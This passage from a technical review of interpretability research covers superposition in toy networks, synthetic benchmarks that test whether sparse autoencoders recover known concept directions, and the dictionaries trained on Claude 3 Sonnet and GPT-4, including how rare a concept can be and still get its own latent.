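Here the formula predicts a critical width of about 265 dimensions, reasonably close to what the trained networks needed. This width grows the same way as the compressed-sensing bound, although this decoder takes only one step. The formula's constant factor, which happens to be 1 for these values, is less reliable. The formula predicts a lower critical width when active values vary less, but the trained networks needed a higher one. A numerical version of the theory predicted this trend correctly.

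Far below the critical width, most of the loss comes from the concepts left out, so it grows in proportion to k and hardly depends on d. Far above it, most of the loss comes from interference, and it grows roughly as k² and halves when the width doubles, a pattern that researchers have also looked for in language models.

A concept represented in this sense may still be hard to read. At the critical width, dividing the loss formula by the concept's variance gives an unexplained fraction of one half, so R² is only about 0.5. An R² of 0.9 would take roughly 1,200 dimensions, which would reduce the gap from about 29 to about 8.

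In the same experiments, training found better directions than chance. In a variant that forced all columns to have the same length, the average squared overlap fell to the theoretical minimum given earlier. When d was not too small compared with m, training also changed the shape of the interference, making the large positive values that get past the bias and the ReLU rarer than in a normal distribution. Both advantages over random directions become small when m is much larger than d.

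Real concepts vary in frequency. Guo and colleagues made the i-th concept active with a probability proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε means greater inequality. With 10 concepts active on average and ε = 0.2, the most common concept is about five times as frequent as the average one. Greater inequality raised the critical width, because leaving out rare concepts adds little to the loss, so they are the last to gain a direction. It also lowered the loss, because the common concepts took up more of the space and suffered less interference.

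The two groups remained distinct up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, lengths declined gradually from common concepts to rare ones, with no clear boundary between represented and missing concepts. Word frequencies in ordinary text fall off with an exponent close to 1. If the concepts in a language model are at least as unequal in frequency, the model may have no sharp transition, and the number of concepts it represents would depend on the length chosen as the cutoff.

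### Correlated concepts

The experiments so far used independent concepts. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on correlated ones, concepts that were always active together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. With even less room, two of them merged into a single direction representing their sum. Concepts that were never active together got opposite directions. In a network with two groups of ten concepts in ten dimensions, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between the groups. This limits the harm from overlap, which is greatest between concepts that are active together.

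Such overlap can also help, as in the earlier example of "December" and "Christmas". To study this, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real text. The concepts were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input showed which of these words occurred in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. These concepts are known exactly and have realistic correlations, though they are not a language model's own concepts.

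Interference can help when two concepts always have the same value. If both are stored in one dimension with weight 1/√2, the linear reading of the first is z₁/2 + z₂/2, which equals z₁ because z₁ = z₂. Half of the correct answer comes from the concept itself and half from interference. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 when the concepts are stored in opposite directions with weights of 1 and −1. More generally, if all inputs lie in a d-dimensional subspace of concept space, a linear network can rebuild them perfectly with squared weights that add up to d. If a ReLU filters out interference instead, the sum is about m, the number of concepts. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours the arrangement that uses correlations.

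Networks trained on an artificial dataset of twelve "months", each most often active with its calendar neighbours, used both strategies. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle in calendar order. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each month had its own dimension. In the networks trained on text, the real months also formed a circle at a width of 1,000, and a linear decoder read them with an R² of 0.98. Words with related meanings formed clusters at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

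A concept is hard to recognise alone if its reading depends on the other concepts present. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on ordinary passages but close to zero when they appeared alone. The other words improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the passages containing it. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading, so the network used both strategies for a single concept.

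These experiments also show why the number of columns in W is a poor count of concepts. In a network of width 800, Prieto and colleagues tested which words a decoder could recover at a threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words passed with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear one. That is about 6 recoverable words per dimension, compared with 12.5 if all 10,000 words are counted. Words with an R² below 0.3 still lay in sensible clusters, so clustering with related words doesn't show that the layer stores a concept accurately.

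Shapes can also arise without correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs drawn from 1,000 US cities to predict the compass direction of one city from the other. No pair appeared twice, so the cities had no tendency to occur together. The network still arranged them as a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it was not trained on with an R² of 0.98. The map reflects two quantities that the network computes with, rather than a thousand overlapping concepts. Keeping only the two coordinates in each city's vector reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only the coordinates reduced it to 22 percent.

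### Neurons that mix concepts despite spare room

In the toy model, concepts share dimensions because there are more concepts than dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues argued that neurons can also come to mix concepts by accident, even when there are more neurons than concepts. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review of interpretability research, summarises their account. The weights are random before training, so two concepts may by chance start out most strongly linked to the same neuron. Regularization (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) and noise in the neurons can then lock in this overlap. Lecomte and colleagues proved that a constant fraction of these collisions can produce polysemantic neurons.

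In a simplified model that assigns each of 100 concepts to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of concepts will share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the number of these collisions. Like the rotated directions described earlier, such collisions produce polysemantic neurons in a layer that has not run out of dimensions.

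### Changing the task

The toy model has no activation function in its middle layer, so nothing ties concepts to particular neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there and trained networks with ten concepts and five neurons, keeping the best of 1,000 runs at each level of sparsity. When concepts were active at least half the time, each neuron responded to one concept. When they were active 8 percent of the time or less, every neuron mixed several. At 4 percent or less, each concept corresponded to a pair of neurons, with exactly ten possible pairs for the ten concepts. But this ReLU doesn't help the network copy its input. If the middle layer has a bias, training makes it positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. The team therefore switched to computing absolute values, a task that needs the ReLU.

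The loss matters just as much, because results can become meaningless without the standard loss's penalty for false readings of inactive concepts. Suppose only one concept is active at a time and the loss counts only the error on that concept. A linear network with one dimension and W = (1, 1, …, 1) then has zero loss for any number of concepts, because every output equals the active value. Its output doesn't reveal which concept is active, but judged by this loss, the network would seem to hold unlimited concepts in one dimension.

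A language model is trained to predict text, with no explicit penalty for misreading a concept. Each concept matters only as far as it helps with prediction, and its importance is unknown. Prieto and colleagues came somewhat closer to this situation with a two-layer transformer of width 768, trained to report which of 16,000 words had appeared so far in a text. It too developed clusters of related words and a circle of months, which suggests that these patterns don't depend on the simple autoencoder. But the task still rewarded the network for retaining every word, while a model that predicts only the next word can discard most of them.

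## Controlled experiments: recovering known concepts from activations

In a toy network, a researcher can read the concept directions off the weight matrix. Someone interpreting a language model has only activation vectors and must learn both the directions and the concept values from them. To test methods for this task, researchers choose directions, generate sparse concept values, and sum the directions, weighted by those values, to make artificial activation vectors. They then run the method on the vectors alone and compare its output with the original directions and values.

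### When activations determine the directions

Without further assumptions, activations don't determine the directions. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

h = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the columns of AM account for the activations as well as the columns of A do. Sparsity can single out A, because M⁻¹z usually has many more nonzero entries than z.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that sparsity is enough under two conditions:

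1. Separation: for some constant γ > 0, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. Two different k-sparse concept vectors then never produce the same h.
2. Richness: every set of k concepts occurs together on some inputs, with values so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

Any dictionary that also satisfies the separation condition and reconstructs every activation vector exactly must use at least k entries on some input. If it has fewer than m entries, it must use at least 2k on some input. If it has exactly m entries and never uses more than k, it is A up to the order of the columns. Peng and colleagues illustrate the doubling with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single entry for "tree beside sidewalk" efficiently describes the daily scene, but describing a tree on its own then takes that entry plus another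 for "no sidewalk".

No real dataset is rich in this sense, because there are far too many possible sets of k concepts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the directions may be identifiable from much less data. But some gaps in the data make identification impossible. If "tree" and "sidewalk" always occurred together with equal values, they would only ever contribute multiples of the sum of their directions to the activations, and no method could recover the two directions from that sum.

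A second theorem covers dictionaries with fewer than m entries. It assumes that every pair of concepts sometimes occurs apart. If the dictionary uses a suitable number of active entries and reconstructs nearly as well as its size allows, its entries approximate the directions of the most common concepts. Larger dictionaries add rarer concepts. An adjusted version of the theorem holds when some concepts occur only together with a broader one. Both theorems describe dictionaries whose reconstruction is at or near the best possible, and training may not find such dictionaries.

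### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

Since an SAE's training rewards reconstruction, it is tempting to take accurate reconstruction as a sign of correct directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a gap of 32, and an average of 20 active concepts. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which nobody could do for a real model. The four designs they compared differ mainly in how they limit the latents:

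- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so the number can vary between inputs.
- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold.
- Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself.

When all concepts were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the activation variance. BatchTopK had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 concepts.

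Korznikov and colleagues then let concept frequencies range from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Peng and colleagues' theorem predicts this bias toward common concepts when the dictionary is too small. Here the dictionary was the right size, so the rare concepts were missed for some other reason.

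A rough calculation shows how wrong directions can reconstruct so well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes about 12 percent of its squared length. If this step were repeated on the remainder, and each of 20 steps removed only 6 percent of what was left, together they would remove 71 percent. A large dictionary of random directions can approximate most vectors fairly well, provided the encoder chooses well among them.

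### SynthSAEBench

Real concepts are correlated and nested, unlike those in this test. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to include both properties at a larger scale. It generates activation vectors in four steps:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, a gap of 21, and push them slightly apart.
2. For each input, draw one normally distributed number per concept, with correlations that come from 25 shared random factors. A concept becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer concepts. The intended frequencies run from 40 percent down to 0.05 percent.
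3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the concepts, which form 128 trees. A concept such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Multiply each active direction by its concept's strength, which averages between 4 and 5 before the hierarchy is applied, and add the results to a small constant vector.

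On average, 34 concepts are active in each vector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million such vectors, because they think dictionaries for language models also have fewer entries than the model has concepts. With one concept per latent, an SAE of this size can recover at most a quarter of the 16,384 concepts.

The experiments compared five types of sparse autoencoder: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, the original design with a penalty on the latents, and matching pursuit. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Each latent received an F1 score for detecting the concept whose direction it most resembled. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the concept is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the concept is present).

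The Matryoshka SAE had the best F1, about 0.88, and its directions matched the true ones most closely, but it reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed best, but its F1 scores were poor and its directions matched the true ones poorly. F1 is averaged over latents, and several latents can resemble the same concept, so an F1 of 0.88 doesn't mean that the SAE found 88 percent of the concepts. Stronger correlations between concepts generally improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated concepts into one latent.

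Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, with either 20 or 100 active latents. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between true directions and their closest learned ones:

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Average similarity, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Average similarity, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
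| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The Matryoshka SAE ranks last here, although it ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own runs. The two teams used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so the ranking of the designs is still unsettled. Both teams found that an SAE can explain most of the variance in the activations even when its directions match the known concepts poorly.

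### Too few dimensions

Recovery can fail because the layer has too few dimensions, the learned directions are wrong, or the encoder can't use the directions even when they are correct. Researchers can tell these causes apart by giving the recovery method part of the correct answer.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of dimension by supplying the true concept directions and solving a sparse optimization problem for each input. With m = 50 to 200 concepts, of which k = 3 to 10 were active, the recovered values became nearly perfect once the number of dimensions d passed roughly 2k ln(m/k), as compressed sensing predicts. For 100 concepts with 10 active, that is about 46 dimensions. SAEs also improved as d grew but levelled off at much lower accuracy, so a lack of dimensions can't explain their remaining errors.

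The same formula gives about 420 dimensions for SynthSAEBench, which has 768. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent concepts and confirmed that these concepts are readable. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, well above the best SAE. The probes were trained with labels, which an SAE does not have, so the comparison shows only that the activations contain the information.

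In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the formula gives about 200 dimensions, twice the number available, so even an ideal decoder might fail to read the values exactly. But the layer was wide enough to identify directions, since TopK found nearly all of them when frequencies were equal.

### A weak encoder

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the one-step encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't exactly recover every sparse concept vector if two or more concepts can be active at once, even where sparse optimization can. The paper calls this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the SAE saves computation by learning one formula for all inputs instead of solving a separate optimization problem for each.

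The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane show why. Suppose values can't be negative and at most two concepts are active, so that sparse optimization can recover them. The encoder's reading of concept 1 depends on a single number, e·h, for some vector e. The reading must equal z₁ whatever the value of concept 2 or 3, so e must be perpendicular to both a₂ and a₃. No nonzero vector in the plane is. In general, e would have to be perpendicular to every other concept direction, which is impossible when those directions span the activation space.

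The theorem concerns exact values on every input and doesn't give the size of the errors. To measure them, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 concepts, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. They paired latents with concepts one to one and averaged the correlations between their values. I'll call this average the matched correlation; a perfect score is 1.

Among encoders trained directly on the true concept values, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. When the true directions were supplied instead, a hidden layer improved the score by nearly 10 percent, and optimizing the values separately for each input did best. Both tests isolate the encoder, because wrong directions can't affect the results.

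The result changed when the methods also had to learn the directions. Optimizing the values with the SAE's own dictionary gave about the same score as the SAE encoder. Sparse coding, which alternates between estimating the values and updating the directions, scored more than 10 percent higher. This suggested that a better encoder helps little if the directions are wrong.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and asked a language model to describe 500 latents from each. They scored each description by how well it predicted when the latent was active. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the standard one. Stronger encoders therefore needn't produce less interpretable latents, but the scores don't measure whether the latents match GPT-2's own concepts.

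Later experiments make a stronger encoder alone look less promising. Vompa's iterative encoder brought little or no benefit on a language model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the width on SynthSAEBench from 1,536 to 256 dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its F1 and its directions got worse. The other designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit probably explained more because 4,096 dictionary entries cover a lower-dimensional space more densely. If the entries were random, the best match for a given vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 in 256 dimensions and 0.10 in 1,536. An encoder that searches step by step can exploit such accidental matches.

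### Wrong directions and new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested an SAE's directions separately from its encoder by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with optimization for each input. They also tested new combinations of familiar concepts. The task was to tell whether a target concept's value exceeded 1/2. That concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the other half in the test data.

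A linear probe can fail this test even if it makes no errors in training. The paper analyses three concepts in a plane, with a₁ twice as long as a₂ and a₃. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, a₃ = −a₁/2 − a₂. If concept 1 appears in training only with concept 2, a probe with b·a₁ = 1 and b·a₂ = 0 reads z₁ exactly during training. But b·a₃ is −1/2, so when concept 1 appears with concept 3, the probe reads z₁ − z₃/2. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses half of the cases in which z₁ exceeds 1/2, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent.

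In larger tests with 50 to 10,000 concepts, optimization with the true directions reached about 0.97 accuracy on new combinations at every size, so the task was solvable. With up to 500 concepts, classical dictionary learning, a form of sparse coding, reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

For 5,000 concepts with 10 active, the matched correlations show how much each part contributes. The SAE figures are approximate values for the ReLU and JumpReLU designs:

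| Directions | How the values are estimated | Matched correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True | Optimization for each input | 0.95 |
| Learned by the SAE | Optimization for each input, best setting | 0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | The SAE's own encoder | 0.25 |

Replacing the encoder helped somewhat, but replacing the directions helped much more. The learned directions had about the right lengths, so the error was in where they pointed. TopK was an exception with 100 concepts, as its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. It lost this advantage at 5,000 concepts, where classical dictionary learning also failed, reaching a similarity of about 0.25.

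Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning directions at scale is the main open problem, but their experiments can't fully separate the effect of scale from a shortage of data. They used 5,000 training examples at every size, so with 5,000 concepts, each concept was active in only about ten examples. With 100 concepts, classical dictionary learning needed about 1,000 examples, or 100 appearances per concept, before it worked well. Reaching 100 appearances per concept with 5,000 concepts would require 50,000 examples.

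They also trained classifiers on eight text datasets using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8 percent with classical dictionary learning, 94.6 percent with a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent with the raw activations. These datasets don't withhold any combinations of concepts, so they don't test for the failure seen in the artificial data.

### SAEs that stay close to random directions

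On a real model, researchers can't compare learned directions with the true ones, so they use indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores would reveal wrong directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and restricted some of them. In one variant, every dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Another variant fixed the dictionary at random values, and a third did the same with the encoder weights.

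The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately (chance is 0.5) the single best latent detects a concept such as positive sentiment. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
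| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE kept near its initialization also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description. Across two models with three training runs each, however, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

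Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept direction lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. But an entry can partly match a concept. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any concept direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even at a stricter limit of 0.95, where the editing score was still 0.68, a similarity of about 0.31 to a concept is possible. Training may therefore have given these entries some information about the model's concepts.

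The other two restricted versions can also learn in part. With a random dictionary, the encoder can learn when each latent should be active, which is what probing measures. With random encoder weights, the dictionary can adapt. The experiments show that good scores aren't enough to establish that a latent's direction is a concept of the model, though the directions of fully trained SAEs may still be better than random.

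### How closely artificial data resembles a model

SynthSAEBench assumes that every concept has a single linear direction. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the benchmark's designers had to choose these settings. They consider it a minimum test, arguing that an SAE that fails when the benchmark's assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. Several of its results match findings from language models, including the advantage of probes over SAEs and Matryoshka's good probing scores despite poor reconstruction. But a real model could be easier in some respects, for example if its concepts overlap less than the benchmark's.

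Success on artificial data is weaker evidence. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 percent when Korznikov and colleagues changed only the concept frequencies. On Gemma, restricted TopK SAEs again scored close to fully trained ones, so the researchers attributed TopK's earlier success to the simplified data. The Gemma scores can't confirm this explanation because they don't measure whether an SAE found the true directions.

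## Trained language models: counting concepts with learned dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check a dictionary against, but researchers can train dictionaries on the model's activations, then examine what each entry responds to and whether training a larger one reveals more concepts. The largest dictionaries grew from about two thousand entries in 2016 to tens of millions in 2024, though these totals are not necessarily good estimates of m.

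### From word senses to millions of latents

An early count came from word embeddings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that its senses (clothing, a drawn match, fastening something) would have if each were a separate word. The weight of each sense is its share of the word's occurrences. They tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial words with two known senses and training new vectors. With 10 merged pairs, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was still above 0.7.

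Arora and colleagues then looked for a dictionary that could rebuild every 300-dimensional word vector from at most five entries. About 2,000 entries worked best, or about 7 per dimension. The entries for "tie" included one near "trousers" and "blouse" and another near "scoreline" and "goalless". The researchers settled on 2,000 by repeating the procedure from different random starts. The resulting dictionaries overlapped so much that merging them and removing duplicates gave one of about the same size. This is a sensible test of a dictionary's stability, but it doesn't measure the number of word senses. They noted that English has far more than 2,000 senses, so their entries were too coarse to match them.

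In 2024 two companies trained much larger dictionaries on their own production models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the residual stream in the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. Both teams called a latent dead if it stayed inactive for 10 million tokens.

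| Source of the vectors | Width (d) | Dictionary size | Active per input | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 300 | about 2,000 | at most 5 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | undisclosed | 1,048,576 | under 300 on average | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | undisclosed | 4,194,304 | under 300 on average | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | undisclosed | 33,554,432 | under 300 on average | 65% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 16 million | fixed in advance | 7% |

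The largest Sonnet dictionary therefore had about 12 million live latents, fewer than the GPT-4 dictionary, which had half as many entries. Gao and colleagues kept most latents alive by starting each latent's writing direction the same as its reading direction, and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In some of their tests without these measures, up to 90 percent of latents died.

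Neither company has published the width of its model, so any ratio of latents to dimensions is a guess. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives two guesses for Sonnet's width, about 12,000 dimensions if it resembles GPT-3 and about 8,200 if it is closer to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. At 12,000 dimensions, the three dictionaries would have 83, 333 and 2,833 latents per dimension. Counting only live latents reduces the last figure to about 1,000.

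### The experimenter chooses the size

These ratios depend on the training budget as well as the model. Gao and colleagues also trained a dictionary of about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. That is about 2,700 latents per dimension, close to the 2,833 for Sonnet's largest dictionary at a width of 12,000, although GPT-2 small is far smaller and less capable. According to the LessWrong discussion, another team mostly used a ratio of 2.

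Systematic comparisons from 2025 and 2026 used smaller dictionaries on open models, whose widths are public. Shi and colleagues review SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues with more than 200 dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so these sizes correspond to roughly 2 to 28 latents per dimension. The Gemma dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues compared with near-random ones in 2026 had 32 latents per dimension. These open-model dictionaries are much better documented than the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries, but researchers chose their sizes too.

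Reconstruction error also gives no natural point at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation vector, and so reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent. Such a dictionary would be as sparse and accurate as possible, but we would learn nothing from it about the model's concepts.

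### Splitting, absorption and random starts

Some of the latents added in a larger dictionary divide up concepts that a smaller one already had, while others represent concepts it lacked, and the total number of latents includes both. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

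In an extreme case that Shi and colleagues cite, Braun and colleagues found that a dictionary trained to preserve a model's activations had 593 latents for a single direction. The activations varied more along this direction than along any other, so errors there added heavily to the training loss. Yet after the first token, replacing the direction's value with one from another input did not change what the model did. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output had only two latents for that direction.

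Two latents can also lie on nearly the same line. Among the most frequently active latents for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues often found pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, with one latent in the pair having no clear meaning. They suspect that training failed in these cases, and that the unclear latent cancels false activations of the other.

A different problem, absorption, affects general concepts. Suppose "golden retriever" occurs only together with "dog", and the model stores the two along perpendicular directions of length 1. For a text about a golden retriever,

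h = a_dog + a_retriever

A dictionary that matches these concepts needs two active latents with value 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the retriever entry instead pointed along the sum, the dictionary would need only one active latent, with value √2, and the penalty would fall to 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every text about dogs equally well, so training favours the second. Its "dog" latent does not activate on golden retrievers, because the more specific latent has absorbed its contribution.

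Absorption doesn't change the number of latents in this example, but a researcher who uses the "dog" latent to find texts about dogs will miss some. Larger dictionaries have more room for specific entries. In SAEBench, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka. The same increase improved reconstruction and the interpretability scores for every design, so these scores don't reveal the problem.

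The geometry of published dictionaries also hints at splitting. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest overlap between entries with √(20 ln(n)/d), a limit for n entries in d dimensions that the paper derives from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Dictionaries often exceed this limit. For 65,536 entries in 2,304 dimensions, the limit is 0.31, whereas the largest overlap between random directions would be only about 0.14, so a dictionary that exceeds the limit must have some entries much closer together than chance would place them. The paper treats this as a defect. Splitting would produce such close pairs, but so would a model that gives related concepts similar directions. The largest overlap isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations or to determine how many latents are affected.

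Repeating the training from another random start is a more direct check on whether the activations determine the entries, and the word-embedding atoms largely passed it. Templeton and colleagues published only one dictionary of each size for Sonnet, so their dictionaries can't be compared this way. Similar quality scores can't replace this check. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries whose entries had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values, and these scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. Two such dictionaries with different random starts would have very different entries. Even two entries that moved as far as allowed towards the same concept would typically have a similarity of only about 0.36, because the rest of each would still be random.

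The scores are also noisy. Shi and colleagues describe Chanin's audit of the SAEBench measures, which compared variants of a dictionary using three random seeds. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only 7 of 34 versions of the measures.

### How rare a concept can be

How often a concept occurs strongly affects whether a dictionary includes it. Templeton and colleagues tested this with 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, so they could estimate each concept's frequency by counting the word. To look for a concept in a dictionary, they gave Sonnet a prompt ending with that concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to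 the concept.

Common concepts were usually present and rare ones usually absent. For each dictionary, the researchers found the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of being included. It was always slightly below

f = 1/N

where N is the number of live latents. When they multiplied the frequencies by N, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

The largest Sonnet dictionary has 12 million live latents, so its cutoff is about one mention in 12 million tokens. A small coffee shop that the text mentions once in a billion tokens is about 83 times too rare to meet it. A dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including the shop, or about 2.9 billion latents in total if 65 percent of all latents died again. Each latent has one weight per dimension for reading and one for writing, so at a width of 8,192, the billion live latents alone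 would need 16 trillion weights for a single layer.

The data requirements would be large too. Gao and colleagues trained their 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent. At the same rate, a billion latents would require 2.5 trillion tokens. The requirement might grow more slowly than that, because in smaller dictionaries the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew only as about the 0.65th power of dictionary size. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, since the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all of Sonnet's concepts, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet itself.

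Zipf's law could plausibly explain the relation f = 1/N. As in Peng and colleagues' theorem, a dictionary too small to cover every concept does best to cover the most common ones first. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the n-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If concepts do the same, the rarest concept in a dictionary of N entries has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law only as speculation. They also couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the model's training data mattered more than its frequency in the dictionary's training data, because the two datasets were very similar.

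The count of live latents depends on how dead ones are defined. A latent that activates on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43 percent chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million, if its activations are independent. Some latents counted as dead may therefore have been working detectors for very rare concepts.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the model. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60 percent of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out, though, that a model could also specify a place such as New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

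We could use the relation to estimate m only if we knew how rare a concept can be and still have its own direction in the model. A dictionary would need about 100 million live latents to reach the limit if it were one mention in 100 million tokens, and about 10 billion if it were one in 10 billion.

### What dictionaries leave unexplained

The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35 percent. Researchers sometimes call the unexplained part dark matter. If it consisted only of concepts too rare for the dictionary, it would disappear as dictionaries grew. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-4, in which the unexplained share U depends on the number of latents n and the number active at once, s:

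U = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln s − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln s ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln s)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it sets a floor. The formula gives these values:

| Latents (n) | Unexplained, 32 active | Unexplained, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| unlimited | 20% | 18% |

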